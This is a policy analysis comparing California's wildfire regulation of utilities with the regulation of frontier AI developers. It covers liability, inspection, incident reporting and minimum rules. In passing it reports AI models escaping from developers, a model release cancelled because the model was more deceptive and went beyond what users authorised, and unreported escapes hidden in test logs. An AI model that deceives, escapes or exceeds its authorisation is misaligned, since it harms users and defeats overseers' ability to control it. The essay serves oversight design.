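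A single case chosen for its resemblance to AI can show how a scheme might fail, but not how often such schemes fail. We can already check part of Joseph's argument, though, and AI laws have arrived much faster than the wildfire case would suggest, although SB 53 requires less than the wildfire laws do. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and SB 53 took effect little more than two years later. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California's utilities, by contrast, filed their first plans under the modern wildfire laws more than ten years after the commission began work on fire safety rules.

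AI companies also seem to respond faster to each other's accidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes by their own models within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, while PG&E changed little after San Diego's fires in 2007.

### Where the analogy holds

The table compares utilities and AI developers on seven conditions that made the wildfire scheme difficult to run or helped it work.

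| Condition | Utilities | AI developers | Problem in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials refuse a plan safely? | Refusal raises the cost of an essential service | Older models stay available if a new one is delayed | Milder |
| Can outsiders count failures? | Often, because fires are visible | Rarely, because developers hold most records | Worse |
| Do checks keep up with changes? | Findings arrive late, but equipment changes slowly | Frameworks and models change within months | Worse |
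| Can officials compare firms? | Similar equipment, different terrain | Public models, secret safeguards | About equal |
| Who pays for safety? | Mostly customers | The developer | Worse without common rules |
| How strong is liability? | Strict for property damage | Largely untested | Worse |
| Does the authority have experts? | Very few until about 2020 | Some, but companies compete for them | Equal or worse |

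### Refusing without hurting the public

Rittiman (2022) reported in *PG&E quietly declared 'safe company' by Gov. Newsom's administration* that the state had renewed PG&E's safety certificate soon after investigators blamed its power lines for the Dixie Fire, which burned almost a million acres. Joseph's interviewees said Energy Safety was very reluctant to deny a certificate, and as of 2023 it had never done so. A denial would raise the utility's borrowing costs, which customers could end up paying. One interviewee called the review of wildfire plans a "negotiation, not a binary decision".

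A regulator can reject a firm's proposal more easily when it has an alternative ready. California bars utilities from disconnecting customers for overdue bills during extreme heat. The commission had told the large utilities to propose better protection, and they proposed keeping 100°F as the backup threshold. In July 2026 the commission rejected the proposal and lowered the threshold to 90°F, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California restricts utility shutoffs as dangerous heat ripples across state* (2026). It gave the utilities six months to adopt a more protective standard for each region. Rejecting the proposal did not endanger anyone's electricity supply, and the commission could set a temperature limit without knowing much about how a utility runs its network.

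AI regulators should find refusal even easier. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Zvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that GPT-6 Astra had come out less than a month earlier. Customers could keep using that model, so the public would have lost little if an official with the power to block the new one had done so.

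This advantage may not last. If companies come to rely on the latest models to defend their computers, for example, delaying a new model could leave them exposed to attackers who use a rival developer's model. Joseph warned that dependence on updated AI systems could make regulators as reluctant to act as they are with utilities.

### Counting, checking and comparing

Utilities' equipment has started thousands of recorded fires, and fire agencies investigate many fires themselves, so the utilities commission can estimate the share that electrical equipment causes. According to Mondaq, the commission's estimate is that power lines and electrical equipment caused about 6% of California's wildfire ignitions from 2022 to 2024. Nobody can estimate what share of this year's computer intrusions came from escaped AI agents, because much of the evidence is in developers' records. An AI regulator therefore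 depends even more than the utilities commission on what firms report.

Late checking is also a bigger problem in AI than in wildfire safety. In May 2026 the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Releases PacifiCorp’s 2024 Vegetation Management Audit Report* reported that PacifiCorp had completed only seven of 13 vegetation initiatives in 2024. The finding came well over a year after the work was due, but it was still useful because a pole that needed clearing in 2024 probably still needs it.

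By contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, or about one every five weeks. If a regulator took as long to check the February version as Energy Safety took with PacifiCorp, it would not report until mid-2027.

Counting versions exaggerates the problem somewhat, because some of the changes were small. Anthropic (2026) says the first April revision mainly clarified the text. The second strengthened oversight by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the models change quickly too, so a test of last year's model may provide little information about this year's.

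AI regulators could avoid most of the delay because an evaluator with access to a model can start testing it immediately. But they would need that access before release, and SB 53 doesn't provide it.

AI companies are easier to compare than utilities in one respect, because anyone can give the same task to several companies' released models, while researchers can't experiment on PG&E's power lines. But outsiders can't examine unreleased models or their safeguards this way. Anthropic also warns that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. As with utilities, comparison works only where the regulator can get equivalent information from each firm.

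### Who pays, and who is liable

Utilities recover most approved safety spending from their customers, so decisions about rates affect their plans. In June 2026 regulators let Edison reduce its targets for burying lines and increase those for covering them, according to the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety's *Energy Safety Issues Decision Approving Southern California Edison's Petition*. Edison asked for the change because it had received less money than it wanted in its latest rate decision, not because of new evidence about fires. The change may still have been sensible, since covering lines is usually better value.

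California has also reduced the incentive to choose expensive projects. SB 254 prevents the utilities' shareholders from earning their usual return on the first $6 billion of approved fire-prevention investment until the end of 2035, according to PolicyRisk.

AI developers have the opposite incentive from utilities because they pay for their own safeguards and may lose customers while they wait for a model to pass safety checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow its releases. Anthropic says it can't commit on its own to everything it recommends for the industry, because its rivals might not follow. A developer may therefore spend too little on safety of any kind unless its rivals face the same rules, whereas a utility may spend too much on profitable safety projects. However, officials can demand more from developers without raising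 electricity bills.

Utilities face much stronger liability. On 31 August 2026, after California lawmakers failed to cap what utilities might owe for fires, PG&E's shares fell by more than 18% and Edison's by 24%. T&D World's *California Compromise on Wildfire Reform Leaves PG&E, Edison More Exposed* puts the loss at about $5 billion for each company. Regulatory penalties are usually much smaller. *PG&E faces $22M penalty for Mosquito Fire under proposed agreement* (Lutz, 2026) describes a settlement over a 2022 fire that burned more than 75,000 acres. The penalty came nearly four years after the fire and is less than half a percent of what PG&E's shareholders lost on 31 August.

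Joseph's interviewees also thought liability influenced utilities more than penalties did. Liability helped persuade SDG&E to improve after the 2007 fires, but PG&E was subject to the same law and still went bankrupt, with up to $30 billion in claims. Liability has little effect if managers underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, and a company can't pay more than it has. CalMatters' *Newsom makes last-minute push to help California utilities facing wildfire bills* (2026) cites an estimate that the Eaton fire caused $24 billion to $45 billion in losses. The state's original wildfire fund was $21 billion, and customers were paying for half of it.

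SB 53 does not make AI developers automatically liable in this way, and courts have barely begun to decide how older laws apply to AI agents. Developers therefore have less reason to look for dangers that their frameworks leave out.

California may bring its utilities closer to the AI developers' position. Mondaq's *Looking Ahead At California’s Shifting Wildfire Liability Landscape* (2026) describes a state proposal under which utilities would pay only when they are at fault. Taylor's *California regulator calls wildfire liability system 'not sustainable' after reform deal fails* reports that the utilities commission has since called the present system "not sustainable". If the law changed, a utility could use its approved plan in its defence, as utilities in Idaho and Montana already can.

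### Building an expert regulator

The utilities commission went ten years without a wildfire specialist, but Energy Safety, which took over this work, learned fairly quickly. It said in its reply to the California State Auditor (2022) that it had evaluated 17 wildfire plans in more than 50 technical areas within two years. Joseph's interviewees considered the agency highly competent, although some had worked with it. Its record suggests that a government can build a useful regulator within a few years if it gives the agency one job and enough staff.

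An AI regulator would start with some advantages, because governments already employ people who test models. But it would have to compete for staff with some of the world's richest companies, and its experts' knowledge would go out of date faster. These problems are worst for a small state office and less severe for the EU, which has a panel of 60 outside experts.

### Random inspection

Random inspection is most valuable where outsiders can't count failures, so it matters more for AI than for wildfire safety. Unannounced visits to PG&E's lines revealed poor tree work in 2019, and the company's later inspection results were much better. The equivalent for AI would be for inspectors to examine records that the developer did not select.

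Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all its critical AI development work. Suppose 1% of the test runs in such logs contain an escape that nobody reported. An inspector who examines 300 runs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one run in 10,000 contains an escape, the chance is 3%. Random inspection can therefore reveal careless practice, but a clean result is weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen.

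The main objection is that the developer controls the logs, so an inspector can't select a run that the developer never recorded. One solution is to compare the logs with a separate source, such as a cloud provider's records of computing use, and ask about any work that appears in only one of them.

### Reporting near misses

Researchers later used data reported under California's fire-reporting rule to determine which of PG&E's safety measures worked. AI developers could produce similar data. OpenAI, for example, says it now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, so it already collects much of what it would need to report.

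But the state may use the reports against the company, as California has done with some of OpenAI's disclosures. The law could reduce this problem by protecting companies from penalties when they report promptly and punishing concealment heavily. The protection should cover only the failure to prevent a minor incident, or a careless company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it. PG&E opposed fire reporting partly because it feared new legal claims, so this protection might also reduce companies' resistance to a reporting rule.

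### Making past compliance count

Energy Safety says a safety certificate does not confirm that a utility is fully complying with its wildfire plan. In 2022 it told the auditor that it "should not and cannot" reject a new plan because of how a utility had carried out the last one, but its director said it could consider completed compliance findings when issuing certificates if the Legislature changed the law. Evidence from chemical plants supports considering those findings, because promises to self-police predicted better behaviour only at plants with clean records.

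Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own safety policy and found a few lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late and tests that lacked some basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities. It decided that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. The lapses were small, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them. But an outsider should judge a company's record, because here the company assessed its own lapses and then relaxed the rule it had missed.

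Old findings may not reflect a developer's current methods, and this problem is greater in AI than it was for utilities. Punishing every admitted lapse would also discourage companies from looking for lapses. A regulator could instead use a developer's record to decide how often to inspect it. The regulator would inspect a developer more often if it frequently missed its promised tests. This would provide current evidence without blocking the developer's next model over an old mistake.

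### Paying outsiders who help

California's intervenor compensation programme pays outside groups that make a "substantial contribution" to the utilities commission's decisions. It paid Joseph Mitchell and Diane Conklin while they pushed for fire reporting and maps. Tom Long of The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group, told Joseph that the programme had helped develop outside expertise for regulators. Long's group gets money from the programme, so his opinion is not neutral. But the group also started the case that led to the new heat rule, and joined three others in asking the commission to intervene when the utilities missed their deadline.

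The commission can award less than a group claims. The CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Protect Our Communities Foundation* (2026) awarded $169,290 of the $182,821 the group claimed for its work on four decisions.

Groups often wait a long time for the money. The CPUC (2026) took almost nine months to decide that claim. The CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025) shows claims from February 2024 still pending in August 2025, including one for $123,931. A small group may be unable to pay its experts while it waits. Companies can also fight the awards. In *New Cingular Wireless PCS LLC v. Public Utilities Commission*, AT&T affiliates argued that two groups hadn't made a substantial contribution to a merger case that the commission had dismissed as moot.

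Another objection is that a few experienced groups may collect most of the money. In California's similar programme for insurance, Consumer Watchdog received $1.4 million in 2025, nearly everything the insurance department awarded that year, according to Insurance Journal's *Consumer Group Got $1.4M Intervening in California Rate Filings, CDI Says* (2026).

Such payments would be useful in AI because officials have few experts of their own, but SB 53 provides no hearing where outsiders could contribute. The state would first have to open frameworks to public review and let participants request information from developers, as they can from utilities. It should also pay some costs in advance, so that groups testing a model don't have to rely on its developer for computing power, as METR did.

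### Minimum rules

The heat decision is a good model for a minimum rule. Utilities may protect customers more than the commission requires, but no utility can write a plan that lets it disconnect people at 95°F. A rule like this is most useful where competition or cost gives firms a reason to weaken their promises.

One candidate rule for AI is a ban on live internet access while developers train their most capable models. OpenAI already trains its frontier models without it, and Anthropic suspended live access for its internal evaluations in October. A ban would therefore require little change from OpenAI, and it would stop a rival from gaining an advantage by taking the risk. Officials could enforce it without first agreeing on how capable a model must be to be dangerous.

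The main objection is that a simple rule can block useful work. Developers need to know how a model behaves online before they release it, and if a ban covered all testing, customers might be the first to find out. The rule would need to allow supervised tests under stricter conditions.

Companies may help write minimum rules. Zvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Their technical knowledge would be valuable, but the rules would be minimums only if the companies couldn't relax them at will.

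### The case for waiting

Some people would accept a few years of weak knowledge to avoid locking in the wrong standards. PG&E's sensitive breaker settings are an example of what early rules might prevent. From late July to early November 2021, the settings caused nearly 600 unplanned blackouts affecting more than 650,000 customers, and the average customer lost power for over 17 hours. PG&E said ignitions had fallen by about 46%, but there were no independent estimates yet.

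The auditor wanted the Legislature to make utilities identify the circuits that often had these blackouts and explain how they would improve those circuits. Energy Safety replied that discouraging the settings could be dangerous. The auditor's proposal would not have banned the settings, but a strict limit on blackouts might have. Warner and colleagues later found that the settings prevented far more fires than PG&E's other measures.

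A similar mistake could happen in AI. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. OpenAI is already rewriting thresholds that largely date from 2023. If a law had fixed those thresholds, developers might now be spending time on outdated tests, and officials might treat a pass as proof of safety. Schuett and colleagues argue that frontier developers can cope with the uncertainty that broader principles would create.

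*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues instead that uncertainty about the best approach should not delay action, and considers measures ranging from self-regulation to licences for releasing models. The history of wildfire regulation partly supports the argument against delay, because the utilities commission learned little during its years of debate over maps and plans.

The case for waiting is strongest for detailed limits on what models may do, where a wrong choice could be damaging and hard to reverse. It is much weaker for inspections and incident reports, which give regulators the knowledge they need to set those limits. In 2008 the commission could have required utilities to report every fire even though it didn't yet know which lines were dangerous, and it would then have had six more years of data to help identify them.
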